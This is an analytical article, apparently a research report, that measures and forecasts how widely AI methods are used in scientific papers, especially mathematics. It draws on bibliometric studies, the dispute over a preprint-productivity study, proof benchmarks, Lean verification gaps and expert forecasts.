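The share of papers with AI methods identifiable from the abstract grew by a factor of 4.2, while the share identifiable from the full text grew by a factor of 2.2. Nearly half of the apparent growth in abstracts therefore came from authors becoming more willing to name their AI methods there. Studies of abstracts probably understate how common AI methods are and overstate how fast they are spreading.

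Castro-Torres and colleagues had expected abstracts to name AI less often as it became routine, but they named it more often. They suggest that authors now report AI methods in a more standard way. Authors may also have learned that AI terms attract readers. Either way, by 2024 AI had not become a tool that researchers rely on without mentioning it, as biologists do with their statistical software.

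### The latest shares by field

The newest figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. In the Web of Science, a selective index of journals, AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose 26%, from 63,547 in 2024 to about 80,150 in 2025. Stanford HAI warns that this count covers papers that mention AI and is weak evidence of the quality of AI-enabled discovery.

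| Group of fields | Castro-Torres and colleagues: AI methods, 2024 | Stanford HAI: AI-related papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Earth science | – | 8.8% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Physical sciences | 10.7% (with engineering and computer science) | 5.8% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | – |
| Natural sciences together | – | 6.8% |

The columns rank the life and physical sciences in opposite orders, and differences in field boundaries explain much of this. Castro-Torres and colleagues count computer science, at 23.5%, among the physical sciences, while Stanford HAI leaves it out and includes mathematics. The two sources also use different denominators. Castro-Torres and colleagues divide by the works that report any method, which were about half of all works in 2024. As shares of all works, their 10.7% and 4.4% would be about 5% and 2%.

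The share of papers that apply AI varies as much within groups of fields as between them. In the life sciences, about 10% of neuroscience papers applied AI in 2024, and molecular biology and plant science were above 5%, while ecology was below 1%. Chemistry and materials science had the lowest shares in the physical group, but these were still higher than in most fields outside it. The spread condition requires a share of one quarter in every subfield, and no natural science is close to that.

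Abundant data explains part of the pattern. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers concentrate in areas with a lot of data, and that an area's popularity, earlier citations and funding priority made almost no difference. Weather forecasters can train models on decades of observations, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now uses AI models in its daily work. Fields with few comparable measurements have much less training data.

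Growth rates can be a poor guide to these levels because a field that started early has less room to multiply its share. Hao and colleagues found that the share of AI papers rose by a factor of 52 in biology and only 11 in geology between 1980 and 2025, yet Earth science has the highest share in the Stanford figures.

Castro-Torres and colleagues found that the use of AI in data collection and analysis had grown exponentially in recent years in every field except mathematics and, to a lesser extent, energy research. Yet mathematicians disclosed AI use in 24% of their preprints in August 2026. The two findings are compatible because the earlier study covered only the years up to 2024 and did not look for other uses, such as getting a lemma from a chatbot.

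### Why this measure moves slowly

Most of the AI in these counts consists of models trained for one task, such as classifying images or predicting a property of a molecule. These spread more slowly than chatbots because building them takes data and skill. Castro-Torres and colleagues leave out chatbots used for spell-checking, literature search or coding because they think such use is unlikely to change what scientists find out. That was reasonable for papers up to 2024 but is less so now that agents can write and run a whole analysis.

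These figures therefore capture little use of general-purpose AI. In the German survey of June 2024, 77.8% of researchers used AI for work at least occasionally, while 4.4% of that year's life-science papers with a method counted as applying AI under the abstract test. The first figure is a share of researchers and the second a share of papers, but a forecast of routine use based on paper counts alone would still miss most users.

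Specialised AI can also become hard to detect in papers. In July 2021, hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold became available. A biologist who looks one up before designing an experiment relies on AI without running any, and the resulting paper may mention only the database. A keyword search of the abstract would miss this use of AI, and a careful reading of the methods might too.

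Because publication takes time, a paper from 2025 often reports an analysis from 2024 or earlier, before agents became reliable enough for research. If the share of new projects that use AI grows by 20% a year and papers appear 18 months after the analysis, then a 6.8% share of published papers means that about 6.8% × 1.2^1.5 = 8.9% of current projects use AI. A constant delay leaves the long-run growth rate correct but hides any recent acceleration. The surge in mathematics preprints in 2026 would take a year or more to show up in journal data.

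### Spreading across journals without mixing

Duede and colleagues found that AI-engaged papers became more evenly spread across journals in every field they studied, especially in the last decade. This is relevant to the spread condition, but average ubiquity across all fields and years was only 0.15, where 1 means perfectly even. They also examined whether the AI papers resembled other work in their field.

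To find out, they used a program that turns each title and abstract into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and places papers that cite each other close together. They averaged the embeddings of a field's AI-engaged papers for each year, did the same for its other papers, and compared the two averages A and B by their cosine similarity,

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|),

which is 1 when both point in the same direction. Between 1985 and 2023 the similarity fell in 16 of the 20 fields. It fell by 12.7% in environmental science, 9.6% in materials science, 7.9% in mathematics, 5.3% in physics and 2.0% in biology. Over the same period, AI papers in chemistry and materials science became 43% more similar to AI papers in computer science.

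A chemistry paper that uses AI still reads mostly like chemistry. The average similarity between a field's AI papers and its other papers was 0.94, compared with 0.71 between its AI papers and those in computer science. Duede and colleagues compare AI work and the fields it enters to oil and water, because it is spreading through them without blending in, but that comparison is too strong for the size of the effect.

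Their further claim, that AI spreads faster where the two kinds of work become less similar, has weaker support. It rests on a regression that explains about 12% of the variation in ubiquity and controls for permanent differences between fields, but not for changes over time that affect all fields. Since ubiquity rose and similarity fell over the same decades, the two would be associated even if they were unrelated.

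A widening gap is still some evidence against the idea that scientists rely on AI without remarking on it. If they treated AI like a microscope, using it would change little about a paper's subject. The keyword test selects abstracts that contain AI vocabulary, so they look different from the start, but that alone would not make the difference grow.

### Gains for scientists and narrower topics

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who publish AI-augmented papers write about three times as many papers a year and receive nearly five times as many citations as those who do not. Junior scientists who use AI take an average of 7.3 years to lead a research project, compared with 8.7 for the others. Rewards this large give other scientists a reason to adopt AI, so the share of users is more likely to keep growing.

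The comparison may exaggerate AI's effect, because the career analysis counts anyone with at least one AI-augmented paper as an AI user, and prolific scientists have more chances to qualify. Suppose half of all scientists write two papers each, the other half write 20, and every paper has a 1% chance of using AI. Even if AI has no effect on anyone's output, scientists with at least one AI paper will average 18.2 papers and the rest 10.2, a ratio of 1.8. Hao and colleagues report that the advantage remains when they compare scientists with similar early careers, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. Their counts of researchers also don't measure repeated use, because one paper is enough to be counted.

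AI papers had 19% fewer authors on average, and most of the difference was among junior scientists, who averaged 1.99 per team instead of 2.89. This resembles the shift towards single-author papers in mathematics, although it comes mostly from an older kind of AI.

The *Nature* study reports a narrowing across science as a whole. Hao and colleagues placed papers in an embedding space like the one that Duede and colleagues used. They drew samples of AI papers and other papers and measured how far the most distant paper lay from the centre of its sample. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and the result held in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people follow up a popular result without building on one another's work.

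The 4.63% contraction is small, and part of it could come from wording. A paper on skin cancer and a paper on earthquakes will lie closer together if both abstracts describe a neural network. Castro-Torres and colleagues found a much larger concentration with a different measure. In most fields, the five most common topics had a share of AI papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. Both results suggest that AI had spread unevenly within fields as well as between them, which again counts against the spread condition.

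AlphaFold is a counterexample to the narrowing. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold's release with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second, which moved attention towards less-studied proteins. Laboratories kept determining structures by experiment at about the same rate, so researchers seem to use the predictions alongside experiments rather than in place of them. Hill and Stein have so far found no similar shift in early drug development.

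The difference may arise because most of the models in the *Nature* study need plentiful data and draw researchers to subjects that have it, whereas AlphaFold provided data on proteins that had none.

Ding and colleagues also found that, among more than a million papers from 2004 to 2024, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which they define as a combination of novelty and citations. Tool papers did best at combining existing knowledge in unusual ways, while adaptation papers did better at introducing new phrases. Individual AI papers can be more original than average while AI papers as a group cover a narrower range, if many of them apply a new combination of methods to the same few subjects.

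## Testing whether AI-assisted work is reliable enough to be routine

Researchers will keep using an AI tool only if it saves them more time than they spend checking its output. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, asking the AI and checking its answer takes c hours, and the answer is right with probability s. A researcher who does the task by hand whenever the answer fails will spend c + (1 − s)T hours on average, so AI saves time only if

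c < s × T.

A literature search easily meets this condition because looking through a list of suggested papers takes minutes. A long proof may not, because checking it can take as long as finding it. Most tests of AI measure s, but routine use depends just as much on c, which is harder to measure.

### Do AI users post more papers?

If AI saves time overall, its users should produce more. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Science* on about 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They used word frequencies to flag abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and counted each author as an adopter from the month of their first flagged abstract. After that month, adopters posted 36.2% more preprints than comparable non-adopters on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN.

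The gains ranged from about 24% for authors on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to about 89% for authors on bioRxiv with Asian names at Asian institutions. Kusumegi and colleagues infer that AI helps most where writing in English is hardest, though a name is a rough guide to someone's first language.

Their method, an event study, lines authors up by their own adoption dates instead of by calendar month. In simplified form, the expected number of papers by author i in month t, which is k months after adoption, is

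exp(aᵢ + bₜ + γₖ).

Here aᵢ is the author's usual output, bₜ covers anything that affects all authors in that month, and γₖ is the change that goes with adoption. Non-adopters have no γₖ, so their papers show what bₜ is. The baseline is the month just before adoption, for which the researchers set γₖ to zero. A γₖ of 0.31 means about 36% more papers than in the baseline month, since exp(0.31) − 1 ≈ 0.36.

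### How busy months can imitate an effect

The weak point is the adoption date, according to Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability p, whether or not its author used AI. A month with n papers then contains at least one flagged paper with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each paper has a probability p of 20% of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 20% in a month with one paper and 67% in a month with five, so an author's first flag tends to fall in a busy month. The month before it, which serves as the baseline, contains no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be quiet. If an author's papers appear at random at an average rate of μ a month, the unflagged ones appear at a rate of (1 − p)μ, which is the expected output of the baseline month. Expected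 output in later months is μ. Output therefore seems to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p), a 25% increase when p is 20%, although the author has changed nothing.

Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output never changed. When they dated adoption by the first flag, a standard test showed a positive effect in 99.8% of cases. When they assigned adoption dates at random, the rate was 4.9%, about what chance should produce.

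They then repeated the original analysis on arXiv data with flags that could not reflect AI use. The table shows their average coefficients as percentages.

| What set the adoption date | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| AI detector, as in the original study | 43% |
| Abstract contains "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| Random flags on 10%, 20% or 30% of papers (average) | 35% |
| AI detector applied to 2020–2022, before ChatGPT | 12% |

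An author's first use of the word "data" thus predicted as large a rise as the first sign of AI use did. Renault and colleagues claim that this design would show an effect whether or not AI had one, not that AI has no effect.

The original team replied in August with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the bias is real but argue that it explains only part of the rise. They also argue that the placebos pick up some of the real effect, because people who write many papers are likely to be flagged at random and many of them had adopted AI. Genuine adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the randomly flagged authors as chance would predict.

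That criticism is hard to settle from the published figures. Randomly flagging 10% of papers gave a coefficient of 0.16, while the formula above predicts 0.11. The extra 0.05 could be a real effect of AI that the placebo picked up, but it would also appear if authors' output varied more from month to month than the formula assumes.

The more useful part of the reply is its new estimates, which avoid or subtract the bias. Where the table gives two figures, an abstract counts as AI-assisted in the first if the detector estimates that more than 10% of it is AI-modified, and in the second if the estimate is more than 50%.

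| Comparison | Estimated rise |
|---|---|
| Excess over random flags set at the detector's own rate | 13% and 20% |
| Authors flagged in 2023: output in early 2024 against early 2022 | 17% and 25% |
| Adopters against a group that includes later adopters | 7% |

Each estimate has a weakness. The comparison of 2024 with 2022 has no control group, so it includes any general growth in submissions. The 7% is probably too low because the comparison group includes later adopters. They may already have been gaining from AI use that the detector missed, and if AI raises output at all, they gained after adopting it. The estimates suggest that AI users posted roughly 7% to 25% more preprints, well below the original 36% for arXiv. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the difference, since people may take up AI just when they have a lot to write. The data end in June 2024, well before today's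 AI agents were available.

### How often AI proofs pass expert referees

More papers are a sign of progress only if they are correct. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, measures correctness directly. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems whose contributors already had a proof of at most eight pages, and discarded candidates that earlier models could reduce to known results. They ran four AI systems themselves, with one attempt per problem and no human help. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

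Seven out of ten is the combined result of all four systems, so a mathematician using only one should not expect to match it. *ProofCouncil* (2026), written by the developers of the strongest system, counts six of that system's answers as correct. The system, also called ProofCouncil, is a harness, software that calls language models many times, splits up the problem and checks the work. The paper also reports that a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12 per problem and solved four of the nine problems analysed. A later press release from First Proof (2026) implies seven correct answers for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT, and the tenth problem may account for both differences.

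First Proof's third batch, published on 14 October, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored each answer between −1 and 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct. A blank answer scored zero, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a wrong proof.

| System | Underlying models | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
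| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

The batch cost $1,888 to run with ProofCouncil and $36 with GPT-6 Astra alone. But a harness does not always help, since MerLean used the same OpenAI model and solved three fewer problems than the model did alone.

These scores are high, but each comes from only ten problems. Nine correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 55% to nearly 100%, and seven with 35% to 93%. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The rise from one batch to the next is therefore only rough evidence of improvement.

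Researchers who rely on a system also need to know when it is wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined to answer five of ten problems and got three of the other five right. Even after declining half the problems, it was right on only 60% of those it answered, which made its answers no more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's. Even a 90% success rate can be too low when results build on one another. If a paper depends on five AI lemmas, each with an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is only 59%.

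The errors were also hard to spot. In the second batch, referees complained that the AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. Some solutions to one problem followed the contributor's earlier paper almost line by line without citing it. Attribution had improved by October but was still weak. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's had adequate citations.

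First Proof probably overstates how often AI would succeed on open problems. Someone had already proved every statement in the test, and the proofs were short. A mathematician with an open problem does not know whether a short proof exists, or whether the statement is true.

### What a Lean certificate covers

Formal verification could remove almost all the work of checking a proof. If Lean accepts a proof with no gaps (which its users mark with the word "sorry") and no added assumptions, the formal statement is a theorem. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, and Lean's check does not cover the accompanying paper.

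In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn the faulty argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result could believe that it had confirmed the faulty argument.

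Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the written paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest theorem in the Lean files needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the Lean files also differ in a bound on the pressure and in the argument for it. Mathematicians often reuse a lemma from a paper rather than its main theorem, and anyone who reuses this lemma as printed relies on a step that the Lean proof does not cover.

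The discrepancy probably does not invalidate the result. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, says he thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The three researchers do not say whether the written proof is correct.

They also show that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation into Lean requires, is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop). No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no program can faithfully translate every possible text. Experts can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code, but that takes time, so the work of checking is greatly reduced but not eliminated.

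An announcement can also claim more than the formal theorem establishes. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, and that this was part of another Millennium Prize problem. A computer had checked the theorem, but after the Lean code came out, Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it establishes existence only in a weak sense, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes unless the proof also includes further properties. Woit is a harsh critic of hype in physics, but his point depends on a published text that anyone can read.

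### The 722 manuscripts

In OpenAI's October release, an AI system produced results much faster than people can check them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model and published the results it judged significant enough. The 722 manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. If each group answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result. That is far below the success rates in First Proof, though OpenAI's problems were probably harder and the company may have left out minor successes.

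Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Fakti relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

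People had found faults in 17 of the 722 manuscripts by the time of those reports. That puts the error rate at a minimum of 2.4%, since nobody could have read all the manuscripts closely by then. The three withdrawals also show how errors spread when results depend on each other.

According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, and the rest depend on the model's written argument. OpenAI says it released about half of the results without full verification, a slightly different figure that may count other kinds of checks. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem the model is good at, which mathematicians need to know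 when deciding whether to ask it a question.

Correct manuscripts may still be of little use if nobody can follow them. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other authors better than before. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas was far more enthusiastic, saying the release began a new era for mathematics. Both he and the critics may be right, since he was judging the results and their complaints were mostly about the writing.

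### When there is no proof to check

No tool checks experimental results the way Lean checks proofs. A computer can confirm that an analysis runs, but not that it answers the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished machine learning research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

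Two cases are too few to give a failure rate. The judges had also worked on the same questions, so they knew them well but may have preferred their own approach. The study still shows a difference between mathematics and empirical science. First Proof gives a system a precise statement, and a proof of it is either valid or not. An open-ended empirical question leaves the agent to decide what to measure and which comparisons are fair, and its code can run without errors even when it decides badly. Machine learning should be one of the easier fields for agents, because the whole experiment runs on a computer.

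### What a skilled user gains

Average success rates are a poor measure of how useful AI is to a particular researcher. In *Large Language Models in Math* (2026), Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, writes that as of August 2026 he uses language models fairly often but doubts that they speed up his research by more than about 15%.

Pixton explains that AI helps most with tasks that never took much of his time, such as writing code for examples, formatting, drawing diagrams and finding papers. If AI instantly did tasks that take up a share f of someone's working time, that person would work 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so a 15% gain corresponds to f ≈ 13%. A larger gain would require AI to help with Pixton's main bottleneck, his own understanding of the mathematics.

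For that purpose he finds language models good at sanity checks and poor at explaining. Before he continues with an idea, he asks one whether he has missed a simple counterexample or a standard argument. He can see at a glance whether the answer contains one, so c is small. He considers AI summaries of papers dangerous because they can omit an essential condition from a theorem.

Full proofs have been much less useful to him. He once asked a model to prove a statement by a method he suggested, and it gave a four-step proof. The first step contained a small observation he had not made, but the other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them, then gave up and found a better argument himself. He would have been better off using the observation and ignoring the rest. By the formula at the start of this section, the days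 of checking took more time than a correct proof was likely to save.

Pixton warns that his experience may not apply to others. Many of his problems involve finding a good formula or a useful description, but AI does better at proving or disproving a definite statement. Heavy users such as Gómez-Serrano may work on problems that suit it better. However, heavy use does not necessarily save time, and neither man measured his gains. Pixton's account is more informative than a bare estimate because he explains which tasks changed and why the others did not.

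### Who does the checking

A researcher who asks AI for a proof does only part of the work of checking it, and referees, moderators and readers do the rest. First Proof gives a rough idea of how much work that is. For its second batch, 30 experts met for two days to referee 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. If they worked on nothing else, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. By comparison, one of the solutions came from a $12 query that took a few hours at most.

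At the same rate, the 722 manuscripts would need about 1,100 days of expert work, more than four years for one person. Checking all 8,203 mathematics preprints of September 2026 within a month would take more than 550 experts working full time. Journals never check preprints that fast, and many papers need less scrutiny than a test does. Still, the comparison shows why making proofs easier to produce does not automatically make them usable.

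Referees can also no longer treat complex writing as a sign that the authors took care over a paper, because a language model can now produce it for weak work too. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that, among preprints without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference. Among AI-assisted preprints, they were less likely to be. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

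arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked AI output puts some of the burden back on authors. It mostly catches the errors that take least time to spot, such as invented references. A gap in the hardest step of a proof, or a wrong sign, would not normally trigger a ban, because human authors make such mistakes as well. The ban may therefore improve references more than it improves proofs. It also has no force over papers on other sites, including OpenAI's manuscripts on GitHub.

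Tao's proposal that authors publish only what they can explain in an expert-level talk is much stricter, because it would limit output to what people can understand. If preparing such a talk took a mathematician two weeks, the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's release would take one person about 15 years. The rule would also address problems that Lean cannot, such as a written argument that differs from the formal one, because a speaker who understood both would probably notice the difference.

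The drawback is that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would have to wait until somebody fully understood it, and other mathematicians could not study it or help explain it in the meantime.

Outsiders also cannot check a result that is announced before its proof is released, as happened with OpenAI's Yang–Mills result. The company announced it in October but gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit complains that this kept the materials secret for a month, during which nobody outside could challenge the company's claims. Within hours of the committee releasing the Lean code, other groups were using AI to produce their own explanations. Tao's rule would not have allowed the October announcement, so outsiders would have had no claim to challenge.

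## Making the forecast

### Fitting a curve to the mathematics data

New tools tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to take them up. The logistic curve is the simplest formula with this shape:

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − t₀))).

Here s is the share of papers at time t, K is the ceiling, g is the growth rate, and t₀ is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling. Rearranging gives

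s / (K − s) = e^(g(t − t₀)).

The left side is the odds relative to the ceiling, K. These odds grow by the same factor every month, so once a forecaster has chosen K, two readings determine the whole curve.

For mathematics, the two readings come from Jin and colleagues, who found that 1.39% of preprints disclosed substantive AI use in March and 14.09% did in the first 20 days of August. The midpoints of those periods are 4.9 months apart. The table shows the curve's calculation for ceilings of 100% and 40%.

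| Step | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds in mid-March | 1.39 / 98.61 = 0.0141 | 1.39 / 38.61 = 0.0360 |
| Odds around 10 August | 14.09 / 85.91 = 0.164 | 14.09 / 25.91 = 0.544 |
| Growth of the odds | 11.6-fold | 15.1-fold |
| Monthly rate g | ln 11.6 / 4.9 = 0.50 | ln 15.1 / 4.9 = 0.55 |
| Months from August to half the ceiling | ln(1/0.164) / 0.50 = 3.6 | ln(1/0.544) / 0.55 = 1.1 |
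| Result | 50% in late November 2026 | 20% in mid-September 2026, never 50% |

Both curves pass exactly through the two readings, but one has AI contributing to half of all new mathematics papers before the end of the year and the other never reaches half. Early data can't show which curve is right, because far below the ceiling the formula is almost the same as s = K·e^(g(t − t₀)), which is exponential growth. A high ceiling with a late midpoint therefore gives nearly the same numbers as a low ceiling with an early one until the share gets closer to the lower ceiling.

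| Date | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2026 | 23% | 21% |
| 15 October | 33% | 26% |
| 15 November | 45% | 31% |
| 15 December | 57% | 34% |

De Bie's hand count is from the week of 16 September, when the curves are only two points apart. He found that 34.9% of new papers in two categories reported using AI for the mathematics. Those categories had 1.28 times the average rate of substantive use in Jin and colleagues' data, so his figure suggests about 27% for mathematics as a whole, give or take 6 points. That is slightly above both curves, possibly because his definition is broader. By mid-November the curves are 14 points apart, and a hand count of 200 papers, with a margin of error of at most 7 points, would be enough to distinguish them.

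The months between March and August fit neither curve well. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve gives 6.1% for June and 9.6% for July, but the actual shares were 4.1% and 7.3%. The odds grew by only 33% from May to June, then more than doubled from July to August, after GPT-5.6 came out. A logistic curve with a fixed growth rate can't produce both changes. Even with a ceiling of 100%, the forecast depends on which months the curve is fitted to. A curve through the March and June shares reaches half of papers in late February 2027, and one through June and August reaches half in late October 2026.

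The definition of substantive use has a fairly small effect on the forecast. Abrishami counted only 6% of August's papers as crediting AI with a substantial contribution. If that share grew at the same rate towards a ceiling of 100%, it would reach half in late January 2027, about two months later than the broader measure.

These counts cover only disclosed use, so a ceiling of 40% could also mean that AI is used in the mathematics of 80% of papers and disclosed in half of those. A flattening curve in 2027 would therefore not by itself show that adoption had stalled.

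### What experts expected for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025 from 277 experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The panel estimated "what percent of publications in the fields of Physics, Materials Science, and Medicine" would in 2030 be "'AI-engaged' as measured in a replication of this study". That study, Duede and colleagues' keyword count of abstracts, put the three fields at about 3% in 2022.

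| Group | Physics | Materials science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Middle half of experts | 15–50% | 15–60% | 20–50% |
| Median member of the public | 20% | 20% | 24% |

The experts' median forecast of about 30% is a weak guide because a tenth of them expected less than 10% and another tenth expected more than 70%. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and staff of policy think tanks. No group was made up of the physicists, materials scientists or doctors whose papers the question is about, although some members may have worked in those fields.

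Much of the disagreement was about measurement. Some forecasters gave low numbers because they expected AI to become as ordinary as the computer, so that abstracts would stop mentioning it. Others pointed out that publishers increasingly require authors to disclose AI use, but those disclosures appear at the end of a paper, where a count of abstracts would miss them. Evidence from *PLOS ONE* favours the higher forecasts for now, since its abstracts became more likely to name AI methods up to 2024. The remaining arguments were about the fields themselves. Optimists cited medical imaging, simulation and the search for new materials, while sceptics cited theorists' conservative publishing habits, privacy rules, and the many medical papers that report observational studies or trials.

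Rising from 3% to 30% in eight years takes growth of 33% a year. As a rough check, Stanford HAI's latest count found that AI-related papers made up 6.8% of natural-science publications in 2025, and that their number had grown by 26% in a year. If that growth continues and the total number of papers grows by 5% a year, the AI share grows by about 20% a year and reaches 17% in 2030. This is closer to the public's forecast than to the experts', though Stanford HAI uses a different method and the natural sciences do not include medicine.

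Yu and Jin forecast much further ahead, predicting that AI's share of Nature Index articles will reach 25% by 2050. They fitted a logistic curve to ten years of data, citing Everett Rogers's theory that innovations spread from a few early adopters to a majority and finally to laggards. The theory explains why growth should slow down but not the level at which it stops. In their data, the AI share grew 7.8-fold between 2015 and 2024, to 3.57%. Logistic curves drawn through only those two years reach 10% in 2030 if the ceiling is 25%, and 13% if it is 100%. By 2050 they reach 25% and 94%. The projection for 2030 therefore depends fairly little on the assumed ceiling, while the one for 2050 is mostly determined by it.

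### Whether experts underestimate adoption too

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had earlier found the same bias on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

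One reader of the institute's post objected that the set had only 15 problems. Four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five solutions added only two to those AI systems had already solved. That makes the jump less dramatic, but a forecast for 2030 had still come true within weeks.

The panel was also cautious about mathematics. Its median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis both appeared in 2026. Mathematicians are still working through both proofs, and a single miss proves little because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. But the panel erred in the same direction on the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* made a milder error of this kind. It expected AI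 to help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs by 2030, but by June 2026 AI was already finishing such tasks within hours in the UCLA project that Tao described.

Forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores may not underestimate adoption to the same degree. A score jumps on the day a company releases a better model, whereas adoption requires thousands of people to change how they work, and the papers take months or years to appear. The panel answered before agents became reliable enough for research in late 2025, so it probably expected weaker tools than researchers now have. That is a reason to raise its forecasts, especially in fields where researchers can use a better model the week it is released. In mathematics, which is one of those fields, the share of papers disclosing substantive AI use rose tenfold in five months. The panel probably underestimated adoption less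 in the laboratory sciences, where experiments, equipment and journal delays slow it however good the models are. *AI in 2030* makes a similar distinction and expects the biggest gains in desk-based research.

### Scoring Tao's forecast

The table sorts the ambiguous terms of Tao's 2023 forecast into a lenient and a strict reading.

| Term | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| "2026-level AI" | The best system anyone used during the year | A system that ordinary mathematicians could use for most of the year |
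| "used properly" | By an expert who checks every step | By any competent mathematician |
| "trustworthy" | Right often enough to repay the checking | Reliable without line-by-line checking |
| "co-author" | Contributes ideas or proofs that would earn a colleague credit | Takes responsibility for the paper |
| Scope | Mathematics | Mathematics and many other fields |

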